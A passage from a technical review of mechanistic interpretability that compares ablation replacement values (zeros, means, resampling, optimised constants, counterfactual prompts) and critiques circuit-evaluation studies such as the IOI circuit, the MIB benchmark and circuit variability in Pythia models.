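They compared six replacements on the 156 attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, using the IOI task. In the table, a counterfactual prompt is the same sentence with new random names, and the loss is the KL divergence from the model's normal output.

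| Replacement | Average loss | Optimal-constant loss as a share of this loss (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampling | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean over task prompts | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual prompt | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

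Replacing the mean with the optimal constant removes two thirds of the ablation loss for the median component. By Li and Janson's reasoning, that two thirds did not reflect lost information. Of the methods in the table, the optimal constant also gives the ranking of components closest to the one from the counterfactual prompt. The two methods give nearly the same loss for the median component, but the average loss is more than eight times higher with the counterfactual prompt, probably because a few components do far more damage when their values come from another sentence.

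The gap also appears in circuits. For IOI circuits with 1,000 connections, replacing everything outside the circuit with optimised constants gave a loss 32% lower than using counterfactual prompts, 62% lower than using means and 88% lower than resampling.

Li and Janson also repeated Meng and colleagues' causal tracing of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject's embeddings with an optimised constant instead of adding noise to them. The average probability of the correct answer was 30.6% on the original prompts, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant. With the constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with 20.2% for the best five-layer window under noise. In windows centred on layers 15 to 23, which seem to matter little, average recovery was 7.0% with noise and 1.7% with the constant. The optimised constant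 shows more clearly where attention matters. But Li and Janson trained a separate constant for each restored component to make its restoration work as well as possible, which may partly explain the high peaks.

The main objection to optimised constants is that they can carry information that holds for every prompt in the task, even though they can't carry information about which prompt the model is processing. If the answer to every question in a dataset is "yes", and one component produces that "yes", the best constant will produce it too. The component's measured importance is then zero, although the model can't answer without it. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging over ABC prompts instead of IOI prompts. Optimisation makes it worse, because the search starts at the task mean and moves towards whatever helps most on the task.

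Li and Janson concede that optimal ablation may bring out mechanisms that the model didn't previously use for the task. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks, since keeping many spare mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. They also limit the risk by training one constant per component, because training one per connection might add to what the model can compute. Ablating every head and MLP layer in GPT-2 small this way still means training about 18,000 numbers. With that much freedom, a low loss shows that the circuit *can* support the behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that the model normally works that way.

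The practical case for constants is easier to accept, because a constant needs no second prompt. Matched prompts must line up token by token, which is impossible for some comparisons. For example, adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of" shifts every later token by one place.

### Zeros, means and swaps on one scale

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats all replacements as different amounts of the same intervention and gives a formula for the amount. It does not pick a best replacement.

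Take a matched pair of prompts, x and x′, and a component whose activation is a single number. Let m be the midpoint of its two activations, and let Δ be its activation on x′ minus its activation on x. The dose λ should be +1 when the component keeps its original value and −1 when it takes the value from x′. The straight line through those two points is

v = m − λΔ/2

where v is the replacement value. Solving for λ gives

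λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Then m is 3 and Δ is −4. Setting the neuron to 3 gives a dose of 0, which removes the signal. Setting it to zero gives a dose of 2 × 3/(−4), or −1.5, so zeroing this neuron inserts the opposite answer more strongly than a swap would. In the toy model, zeroing B was plain removal only because B's activations were symmetrical around zero.

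Mean ablation has a milder form of the same problem. If the neuron's average over the whole dataset is 2.5, mean ablation gives this pair a dose of −0.25, which is close to neutral. For a second pair with activations of 3.2 and 2.8, the same average gives a dose of −2.5, because the two activations are so close together. In the experiments, the dose from mean ablation averaged about zero but reached a magnitude of 5.1 on individual pairs. Resampling from a balanced set of task prompts gives a dose of either +1 or −1, roughly, with about equal probability. The formula also covers optimised constants, although the paper doesn't apply it to them. It implies that a single constant can be neutral for every pair only if all the pairs share a midpoint.

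The experiments used true and false statements and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. In each model, one or two neurons, which the paper calls the core, carried a little over half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers set the core to various doses. At each dose they measured how much other directions further downstream contributed to the right verdict, and fitted a line:

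contribution = own + γλ

The constant "own" is what the direction contributes from sources other than the core. The slope γ measures how the direction's contribution changes with the core's signal. A direction with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the signal on, and one with a negative slope is a counterweight, which works against it.

Of the 81 directions tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The researchers picked directions that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so these proportions don't describe the models as a whole. They fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and tested them at +½ and −½. The out-of-sample R² (the share of the variation that the line predicts) ranged from 0.65 in Mistral to 0.91 in Llama.

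The test doses lay between the fitted ones, so this was interpolation. A curve through the same three points did better than the line, so the result supports a smooth response more than a strictly linear one. Below −1, the response levelled off and the line no longer fit.

### What the slopes imply for self-repair

When researchers disable an important component, other components often seem to compensate, as the backup heads do in the IOI circuit. The dose results suggest that much of this self-repair is already present before the ablation.

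For example, one neuron in Gemma has a line with an own value of −0.33 and a slope of −0.73 for true statements. In the untouched model the dose is +1, so the neuron contributes −1.06, against the correct verdict. If a researcher removes the core's signal, the dose falls to 0 and the contribution rises to −0.33. This rise occurs only because the neuron has less signal to counteract, although it looks like compensation for the removal.

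The same experiment on GPT-2 small used two of the IOI name movers as the core. Ten of the circuit's other heads are in later layers, where the intervention could affect them. Seven of these responded linearly, and all seven were counterweights, including several that Wang and colleagues had classed as backups. The steepest slope by far, −0.89, was for a head already known to suppress the word the model is about to predict.

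If this is right, studies that use different replacements will report different amounts of self-repair in the same model, because they apply different doses. Mean ablation put one of the two name movers outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40% of prompt pairs and the other on 8%.

The finding is evidence against the idea that backup components stay inactive until something breaks. The compensation is still real, because a head that contributes more as the name movers contribute less helps maintain the output, whether it does so gradually or all at once. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* tested a selected set of directions on one main task and ten heads on another, so it doesn't rule out components that respond only when something upstream fails.

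### Swapping and deleting the same component

*Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) applies both a swap and a deletion to each component and compares the damage. A component may matter because it carries content that determines the answer, in which case swapping in the wrong content should do more harm than deletion. It may instead matter because later layers need some output from it to work properly, in which case deletion should do more harm.

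Their method, Interchange-Group Sobol Decomposition, takes the logit difference Y between the correct answer and a wrong one, and calculates

swap index = E[(Y − Y_swap)²] / 2Var(Y)

zero index = E[(Y − Y_zero)²] / 2Var(Y)

The denominator puts both indices on a common scale. The expected squared distance between two independent draws of Y is 2Var(Y), so an index of 1 means the intervention changed the output as much as picking an unrelated prompt would. Guo and colleagues treat an index above 1 as a warning that the intervention has pushed the model into an abnormal state. The swap index minus the zero index is positive for components that mainly carry content.

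They tested factual recall in GPT-2 small on 500 pairs of prompts, intervening at the last token. Their method ranked the first MLP layer first among 24 layer groups, while zeroing ranked it ninth and two other standard measures ranked it eleventh and thirteenth. On the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", the model ranked the correct answer, "Yahoo", first. That answer fell to rank 95 when they replaced the layer's output with its output on "Cologne Carnival can be found in".

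Most of the effect arises because the two prompts contain different kinds of question. When the second prompt kept the same relation (ownership, for example) but changed the subject, the swap index fell from 0.214 to 0.081. When it kept the subject and changed the relation, the index fell only to 0.172. Layer 9, a later attention layer, showed the reverse pattern and depended mainly on the subject.

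The first MLP layer is very close to the input, so its output at the last position probably largely reflects the last word. Swapping that output may amount to changing the last word from "by" to "in". The last word is still content, and zeroing did understate its effect, but this is much less surprising than finding an early store of facts. The comparison also treats zeroing as a deletion. On the dose scale, zero can insert the opposite signal, in which case the subtraction compares two swaps of different strengths.

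### Removing parts in every combination

Optimal ablation uses the replacement that does the least damage. Parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into many simple pieces, can instead use the ablation that does the most damage, because removing a piece that is unnecessary on a given input should do no harm even in the worst case.

The method requires the unnecessary pieces to be removable in any combination, partly or completely. Only removing them all at once would be too easy a test. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so both look unnecessary, but removing either one alone changes it. A decomposition that contains such a pair hasn't separated the model into independent parts.

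There are far too many combinations to check. An earlier version of the method, stochastic parameter decomposition, sampled them by using a mask to scale down each unnecessary piece by a random amount. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the random masks with adversarial ones. During training, the method searches for the partial removals that most disrupt the output and adjusts the pieces until those removals no longer disrupt it. The paper uses this method to decompose a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

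A random mask might miss the pair of pieces that cancel each other out, because it will often scale both down by similar amounts. An adversarial search is more likely to find a mask that removes one and keeps the other. Passing the adversarial test is therefore stronger evidence that a piece is unnecessary on an input, although the search can still miss the worst case. The test always removes a piece of the weights by scaling it towards zero, so Bushnaq and colleagues don't need to choose a second prompt or a reference set. However, the pieces have to be learned under that rule, and the method has not yet been shown to work on models of the size that people use.

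## The case that the counterfactual input defines the question

Researchers disagree about whether swaps, averages or optimised constants best measure what a component does. Miller and colleagues doubt that any of these replacements is best in general, because the replacement partly determines the task a circuit has to perform. Their advice on the IOI task implies that a circuit tested with zeros has to work out both that a name comes next and which name it is, while a circuit tested with means only has to choose between the names. A circuit might therefore score well with means and badly with zeros, and both scores would be correct.

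### Six choices behind one score

The replacement value is one of six choices that Miller and colleagues think a researcher has to state before a test of a circuit means anything definite:

- Granularity: the units into which the researcher divides the model, such as attention heads, MLP layers or single neurons.
- Component type: whether to replace a unit's whole output (a node), only what it sends to one later unit (an edge), or one complete path from input to output (a branch).
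- Replacement value: zero, a mean, noise, or the value from another prompt.
- Token positions: every position in the prompt, or only those that the circuit's description names.
- Direction: damaging the original run or restoring the counterfactual run.
- Set: intervening on the circuit itself or on everything outside it.

A comparison of seven published studies, including those by Vig, Meng, Wang, Conmy and their colleagues, found no two that made the same six choices. Some came close, such as Conmy and colleagues' ACDC and a study of the greater-than task. Both replaced everything outside the circuit with values from a corrupted prompt, at every token, but ACDC did this for single connections and the other study did it for whole paths. Other pairs had little in common. For example, Meng and colleagues restored whole layers at chosen tokens in a noised run, while Wang and colleagues replaced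 the heads outside their circuit with mean values.

The criterion for success depends on the direction of patching and the set of components patched. In a run on the original input, replacing the circuit's activations with counterfactual ones should destroy the behaviour, while replacing all other activations should leave it intact. In a run on the counterfactual input, restoring the circuit's original activations should bring the behaviour back, while restoring all the others should not.

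Restoring the circuit and replacing everything outside it both test whether the circuit is enough on its own, but they can give different results. Restoring the circuit's components in the counterfactual run allows the original signal to travel on from them through connections outside the circuit. Replacing all the outside connections in the original run blocks those routes.

### The scores of the IOI circuit

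Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. They got this figure by replacing the other heads with means over ABC prompts, which contain three unrelated names, and treating each token position separately. Miller and colleagues changed these choices and remeasured the same circuit.

Replacing connections instead of whole heads gave the most surprising result. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections, but replacing the outside heads leaves every connection between the circuit's own heads in place, including those the description omits. When Miller and colleagues replaced the omitted connections too, the median score rose well above 100%. The circuit as described therefore favors the correct name more strongly than GPT-2 small does, which suggests that the omitted connections, on balance, reduce this bias.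 Miller and colleagues find this worrying because the test on connections best matches the original hypothesis.

Resampling from the ABC prompts gave lower scores than averaging over them. The difference was statistically significant when replacing heads (p = 0.00001) but not when replacing connections. Replacing activations at every token position, instead of only where the circuit's description allowed it, also lowered the score.

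Other, seemingly minor changes also affected the score. It rose steadily with the number of ABC prompts in the mean, and Wang and colleagues had used only about seven per template. A mean over a few prompts probably still reflects the particular names in them, so it acts partly like a resampled value. The score also depended on whether the repeated name came first or second in the prompt's opening clause.

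Even the order of averaging and dividing changes a circuit's score. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's differences are 3.2 and 1. Averaging the differences first gives 2.1 / 2.05, or 102%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 80% and 1,000%, which average to 540%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order gives their circuit substantially higher scores.

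Scores for individual prompts also varied widely. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Some of this spread must come from dividing by very small numbers, as in the example, so a score in the thousands doesn't necessarily mean the circuit behaved strangely.

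Comparing the circuit's answers with the model's avoids the division. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, checked whether the two pick the same name on each prompt. With means as the replacement, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts that GPT-2 small answers correctly, but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. With resampling, the figures were 91.2% and 40.6%. The circuit reproduces more of the model's errors under resampling, but at least partly because it makes more errors overall. The model's errors are rare on this task (884 in 100,000 prompts when it has to choose between the two names), so a circuit can miss most of them and still have a nearly perfect average score.

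The choice between means and resampling had a larger effect on a circuit that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When Miller and colleagues replaced all of the model's activations with means, it got about 33% of the answers right, as guessing would. When they used values from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, it got none right, and neither did the circuit on its own. With means, the rest of the model favours no sport in particular. With resampling, it supplies evidence for a wrong one, which the circuit has to overcome. (The researchers who found this circuit were looking for the place where recall happens, not for a complete circuit, so the zero doesn't refute them.)

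### A circuit with a known program

Nobody knows the correct circuit in a trained model, so it's hard to tell whether two scores reflect different tasks or one bad measurement. Miller and colleagues therefore used the two tiny compiled transformers that Conmy and colleagues had used as test cases.

One of them, X-Proportion, reads a string of characters and outputs, at each position, the share of characters so far that are x. For the string y, x, z, x, w, it returns 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5. It uses only one MLP layer and one attention head. The head is connected to both the MLP layer and the input, and it uses the direct connection to the input only for each character's position. It presumably needs the positions to tell which characters come earlier.

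Whether that direct connection belongs to the circuit depends on what replaces its value. If a researcher uses its value on another string, the characters change but the positions don't, because the third character is in third place in every string. The head works as before, so the connection is unnecessary by this test. Zeroing the connection removes the positions along with everything else, and the model fails, so a researcher who used this test would conclude that the connection is essential.

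Conmy and colleagues had defined the correct circuit as the connections that the model needs under zeroing, but they searched for it with three algorithms that used resampling or an approximation to it. None of the three fully recovered the circuit, though Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC did when it used zeros instead. Miller and colleagues kept resampling and redefined the correct circuit as the connections that the model needs under resampling. All three algorithms then recovered it perfectly, both for X-Proportion and for the second compiled model, which reverses a sequence.

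Besides fixing the mismatch between zeros and resampling, Miller and colleagues made two of the algorithms score connections directly. These two had originally scored whole components and then included every connection between two important ones, although such a connection may do nothing. ACDC already scored connections directly, so it provides the cleanest evidence that the replacement was responsible.

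They conclude from this that a set of prompts alone doesn't determine a best circuit. Someone must also decide whether finding each character's position is part of the task. In their words, "The task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology."

Philosophers have made a similar point about explanation in general. Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that a why-question is incomplete without a contrast. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam ate it rather than somebody else, or why he ate it rather than leaving it alone, and a good answer to one may not answer the other. Peter Lipton proposed in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, we must cite a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the history of the second. His example is paresis, a late effect of syphilis that most people with syphilis never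 develop. If Jones had syphilis and Smith didn't, syphilis explains why Jones rather than Smith has paresis, but not why Jones has it rather than another patient with syphilis. Patching from one prompt to another follows much the same rule, since it can't show the effect of anything the two prompts share. On Lipton's account, the answer is still a matter of fact once the contrast is chosen, because whether Jones and Smith had syphilis doesn't depend on what somebody asks.

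### Benchmarks that fix the counterfactual

If the counterfactual helps to define the task, a fair comparison of methods has to use the same counterfactuals for all of them. *MIB* adopts this reasoning, citing Miller and colleagues. It covers four tasks (IOI, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question) and provides fixed counterfactuals for each prompt. Anyone can submit circuits to its public leaderboard, which scores them on prompts the submitters haven't seen.

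The benchmark has eight counterfactuals for each IOI prompt, and its circuit track uses one called ABC. In one prompt, Nick and John visit a car dealership, and the last clause is "Nick offered a nail to". The ABC counterfactual changes only that clause, to "Bob offered a nail to". In the ABC prompts of Wang and colleagues, all three names are new, so "ABC" refers to two different contrasts.

The models process text from left to right, so everything they compute before "Bob" is identical on the two MIB prompts. Wang and colleagues' circuit includes heads that act just after the first mention of the repeated name. Replacing what those heads compute there with MIB's counterfactual values changes nothing, so a circuit could leave them out without lowering its score.

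The multiple-choice science questions show a similar gap. For example, the right answer to how a tiger gets its stripes is "from its parents". All four counterfactuals keep the question and the answer options and change only the options' order or labels, such as from A, B, C, D to 1, 2, 3, 4. A component that retrieves the fact about tigers may have nearly the same activation on the original and counterfactual prompts. Good performance on this task shows that a method can find how the model selects a label, but not necessarily how it retrieves the answer.

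To score a circuit C, *MIB* uses

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is a logit difference, N is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. A circuit with f = 1 does as well as the full model. The benchmark calculates f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and plots the results as a curve. One metric, CPR, is the area under this curve, so it rewards circuits that outperform the full model. The other, CMD, is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, so it penalises them, and a lower value is better.

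A leaderboard like this can rank search methods if everyone cares about the same contrast. It can't show which replacement value to use in the search, because the scoring always uses the counterfactual prompt. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, a fast gradient-based method called edge attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 with counterfactual values, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimised constants. *MIB* describes this as expected, since searching with counterfactual values most resembles the scoring.

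The benchmark also includes one model that the researchers trained to have a known IOI circuit. It scores methods on this model by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random connection from the true circuit above a random one from outside it. Edge attribution patching scored 0.78 with means, 0.77 with optimised constants and 0.73 with counterfactual values, even though counterfactual values did best on the leaderboard task. This does not show that means are better, because the result comes from one model, the gap is small, and a refined version of the method that used counterfactual values scored highest, at 0.81. But the large advantage of counterfactual values in the main scores probably depends a good deal on how the benchmark calculates those scores.

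In 2025, a shared task invited outside teams to compete on the benchmark with the same fixed pairs. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits, with no clear winner. One team averaged the scores of several existing methods. Another dropped connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data, among other refinements. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, another of the benchmark's models, the first team had the higher CPR (1.88 against 1.71) and the second had the slightly better CMD (0.01 against 0.02). Even with the counterfactual inputs fixed, which of these two teams ranked higher depended on the metric.

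A ranking of circuits can change with the counterfactual, as Zhang and colleagues showed by scoring four indirect object identification (IOI) circuits under three replacements. Their score equals 1 when a circuit matches the full model. EAP-IG is a more accurate form of edge attribution patching, and Edge Pruning learns through training which connections to keep.

| Circuit | Size | Means | Resampling | Optimised constants |
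|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 connections | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

The Edge Pruning circuit scores furthest from 1 under means and closest to 1 under resampling, at least partly because Zhang and colleagues chose the Edge Pruning and EAP-IG circuits by their scores under resampling. The hand-built circuit, which Wang and colleagues tested with means, comes second under means and last under resampling. The circuits also differ greatly in size, so the table doesn't show which method is best, even under a single replacement.

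Some newer methods build the counterfactual into the definition of a behaviour. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, defines a behaviour by pairs of prompts instead of by correct answers, and then trains the model to carry it through fewer connections. Each round cuts up to 30% of the remaining connections, replaces them with values from the counterfactual prompt, and trains a small add-on to reproduce the original model's outputs. A cut is kept only if the model maintains its accuracy on the task and its performance on other text. The resulting circuits were smaller than those of the best existing method in 30 of 32 combinations of task and model. But the add-on is trained with those particular counterfactual values and could come to depend on them, so a small circuit that is sufficient with one kind of counterfactual prompt may not be sufficient with another.

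### When two papers can disagree

On a strict reading of this view, every replacement defines its own question, so the 87% that Wang and colleagues reported doesn't conflict with any of the other scores for their circuit, and it's hard to see what would. But researchers don't usually treat results this way. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, for instance, uses a second round of experiments, in which activations are replaced with means, to test whether the results from zeroing are robust. On the strict reading, those experiments couldn't test robustness, because a different result would only answer a different question.

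The strict view seems too strong, partly because some choices don't correspond to questions anyone is asking. Wang and colleagues wanted the average over ABC prompts, and seven prompts per template estimate it roughly. If a larger sample changes the score, the first score was inaccurate. Noise is a harder case. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) varied the amount of noise on GPT-2 small's token embeddings and found that this changed the circuit. The paper treats each amount as a new definition of the counterfactual input, which is formally correct, but hardly anyone wants to know which heads matter relative to one particular amount of noise. A researcher who uses noise to find where GPT-2 stores something should be worried if slightly stronger noise changes the answer.

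Researchers who share a question can also disagree about whether a replacement suits it. A test with ABC means, for example, can't show that someone has found everything GPT-2 needs for the IOI task, because those means supply the information that a name comes next. Li and Janson's argument for optimised constants survives because it also concerns which replacement suits a given question, in their case how well the model could do without a component. A critic has to answer their proof or explain why that is the wrong question. Miller and colleagues show that researchers have to choose a question, but once they have chosen, some replacements suit it better than others.

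Most papers make claims about how the model works, and such a claim predicts the results of more than one replacement. If X-Proportion's direct connection contributes only positions, zeroing it should break the model and resampling it should not. If the head also used the identity of the characters from that connection, resampling should do damage, but it doesn't. The two results are therefore consistent as evidence about what the connection does, and they rule out other accounts. They seem to conflict only when they are treated as answers to whether the connection is "in the circuit". Two papers disagree when their accounts of a model predict different results for the same experiment, even if each paper has so far reported only its own experiment.

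Real models don't come with a program to check against, but some claims about them have passed tests of this kind. Zhang and colleagues used mean activations as the replacement to search for heads missing from the IOI circuit that would explain the model's errors, and added 63 combinations of a head and a token position. On new prompts, the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. When they switched to resampling, the same additions raised the share of errors reproduced from 40.9% to 60.9% and agreement on correct answers from 91.4% to 97.7%. The finding that these heads contribute to the errors holds under both replacements, although the scores and the size of the gain differ.

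*Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin et al., 2026) tested this kind of stability more directly in ESM-3, a model trained on protein sequences. Proteins often contain the same stretch of amino acids twice, and ESM-3 can fill in a hidden amino acid in one copy by using the other. The researchers made counterfactuals by altering the other copy in one of four ways. They replaced every amino acid with a chemically similar one, replaced half with very dissimilar ones, shuffled the order, or masked the whole copy.

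The similar replacements gave the smallest circuits, and most of the components in these also appeared in the circuits from the other counterfactuals. Each circuit stayed about as faithful when Pomerants and colleagues tested it with the other counterfactuals. A search for individual neurons using shuffled copies found 83% of those that the similar replacements had identified. Among those that responded to biological properties, such as chemical similarity, it found 73.5%. One might expect this slightly lower figure, because the search with similar replacements had used chemical similarity to build its counterfactuals.

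These results count against the idea that every change of counterfactual yields a new circuit with its own mechanism, but they are weaker evidence about larger changes. Pomerants and colleagues designed all four counterfactuals to show what the model would do if there were no repeat, so each comparison is between a sequence with a usable repeat and one without. A counterfactual that kept the repeat but changed the amino acid to be copied would test something else, and the resulting circuit could well leave out the components that detect a repeat.

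## The case that circuits vary while the mechanism stays the same

Changing only the words in the prompts can produce a noticeably different circuit, even when the task, the model and the kind of counterfactual stay the same. If the two circuits do the same job, some of the differences between published circuits come from how researchers searched for them rather than from the model.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that circuits often vary while the mechanism stays the same. They call it phantom specialisation when circuits seem specialised for different inputs but are interchangeable.

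### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

The experiments used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Pythia is a family of open language models trained on the same public text. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten filler words, and then the first five words again. The model should then predict the target word, which followed those five words the first time. The task doesn't depend on what the words mean, so the researchers could use rarer or more common words without changing it.

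They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training text and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. For each condition, they ran ACDC three times on each of five models, with fresh words each time, which produced 75 circuits.

The study varies token frequency and keeps the type of replacement fixed. ACDC always used values from a counterfactual prompt, which the researchers always built by replacing the second copy of the five words with random words from the same frequency band. Every circuit therefore reflects the same comparison, between the model's behavior with a repeat and without one. For the choice of counterfactual, the study mainly provides a baseline for how much circuits differ when that comparison stays the same.

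The circuits differ quite a bit. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections they share by the number of distinct connections across the two. In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.37, so two circuits of equal size would share slightly more than half their connections. Circuits from the same band overlapped only slightly more, at 0.39. Across the five models, the difference between same-band and different-band overlap ranged from 0.013 to 0.032, which was statistically reliable but much smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

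In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three runs for a band. Yet a circuit tested on prompts from another run kept between 99% and 102% of its accuracy, on average, in each of the five models.

Circuits for rare words were also larger in the four bigger models. A researcher who ran ACDC only once per band could easily have concluded that these models have extra machinery for rare words.

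### Do the circuits work on each other's prompts?

To check, the researchers ran every circuit on prompts from the other bands, a test they call cross-condition transfer. Accuracy averaged only 2 or 3 percentage points lower than on each circuit's own band. In the largest model, it fell from 88% to 86%.

The average doesn't show that circuits transferred better in one direction than the other. In that model, circuits found on rarer words got 92.1% right on common words, but circuits found on common words got only 71.7% right on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the rare-word circuits are larger and include most of what the common-word circuits contain. But the two figures come from different test prompts, and rare words may be harder for any cut-down model. Results on a second task, subject–verb agreement, fit the size explanation, because the rare-word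 circuits weren't consistently larger there and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

The circuits also share a core, but how much of the accuracy it preserves depends on how strictly the core is defined. Connections found in all five conditions kept 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Adding the connections found in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. Connections found in just one condition contributed almost nothing, and only 1% to 2% of them appeared in all three runs.

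The strict core, meaning the connections common to all five conditions, includes most of a copying mechanism that earlier researchers had described. One head records which token came before each position, and a later induction head uses that record to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. In Pythia-1b, every head the researchers labelled an induction head belonged to the strict core.

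One of the paper's main figures, that "band-specific" connections help other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own, is weaker evidence than it looks. The paper defines these as connections found in only one condition. Adding them to the strict core raised accuracy by 0.12, 0.30, 0.45, 0.51 and 0.76 in the five models. Those gains match the entire gap between the strict core and the full circuit, yet single-condition connections supposedly contribute almost nothing to that gap. The test probably added back everything outside the strict core, including connections that most bands share, which would be expected to help every band. The comparison of whole circuits doesn't have this problem.

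In another test, which did not involve circuits, the researchers copied the residual stream at the last position of one prompt into a run on a prompt from another band. In the four larger models, at the best layer, the output matched the donor prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and whether the two prompts came from the same band made almost no difference. However, the best layer was usually near the end (layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410m), where the stream may already hold the finished answer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model represents answers in the same format across bands, but weaker evidence that it computes them in the same way.

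### Scoring that hides the differences

The scoring method can hide what a circuit is missing. Edge-level scoring keeps only the connections that the search selected. Source-level scoring is more lenient because it keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one connection in the circuit.

The more lenient source-level scoring raised the strict core's accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest Pythia model and by 85 in the largest, where the core's accuracy is only about 12% with its own connections alone. A researcher using the lenient score would think the strict core was nearly complete and would miss that several different sets of connections can make up the missing accuracy.

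### Could the tests have found a real difference?

A finding of no specialisation means little unless the method could have detected it, so Bayat Makou and colleagues built a task with two rules. Depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, the model must either copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the query, or ignore the prompt and answer from a table memorised in training.

The researchers trained ten small transformers on this task, and seven learned both rules. In six of the seven, removing the attention heads in the upper three layers broke the copying rule but left the table rule intact, while removing the MLP layers did the opposite. The researchers therefore knew before running ACDC that these six models used different parts for the two rules.

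The method detected the difference in all six cases. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and worked almost perfectly on each other's test prompts. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and a circuit tested on the other rule got 58% right, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing between the two rules' answers.

This control is useful but easy, because the two rules use largely separate parts of a small model. Subtler differences could still go undetected. The frequency test could reliably detect an advantage only if it was at least about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. ACDC also keeps or removes each connection at all token positions at once, so it would miss cases where two bands use the same connection at different positions.

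### Repeating the tests with other replacements

Three 2026 studies repeated their tests with more than one replacement value. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran the test of added connections with zeros and with means over the counterfactual prompts as replacement values. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the added connections contributed, first on their own band and then on the other bands.

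| Model | Counterfactual prompt: own / other | Zero: own / other | Mean: own / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 12.2 / 9.9 | −11.5 / −12.7 | 11.5 / 9.9 |
| Pythia-160m | 30.4 / 28.2 | 12.7 / 12.7 | 40.1 / 38.6 |
| Pythia-410m | 45.0 / 43.4 | 0.1 / 0.2 | 36.1 / 29.3 |
| Pythia-1b | 51.3 / 48.5 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 42.7 / 35.8 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 75.6 / 73.3 | 0.4 / 0.3 | 14.1 / 9.3 |

With counterfactual prompts, the connections help their own band slightly more. With zeros, this advantage nearly disappears, and the paper concludes that it was a by-product of the replacement, not real specialisation. That seems premature, because in the three largest models the added connections contribute almost nothing under zeroing, so there is no advantage to measure. With means they do contribute, and the own-band advantage in those models is 6.8, 6.9 and 4.8 points, compared with 1.6, 2.8 and 2.3 with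 counterfactual prompts. The differences with means aren't statistically significant, but that doesn't make the advantage with counterfactual prompts an artefact. Bayat Makou and colleagues give a similar warning about their own subject–verb results.

The collapse under zeroing probably has a lot to do with how the counterfactual was built. The two prompts are identical for the first 16 tokens and differ only in the last five. A connection outside the circuit that is set to its counterfactual value therefore still carries correct information about the early part of the prompt, including the target word. Setting the connection to zero removes that information, and setting it to its mean removes most of it, since the target word differs from prompt to prompt. The circuits were sufficient only when connections outside them still carried this information.

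*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests whether a circuit is specific to its task. For six tasks and five models, the researchers took the top 10% of components on each prompt and kept those that appeared on at least half the prompts. Then they compared the damage from removing a task's own circuit with the damage from removing another task's circuit.

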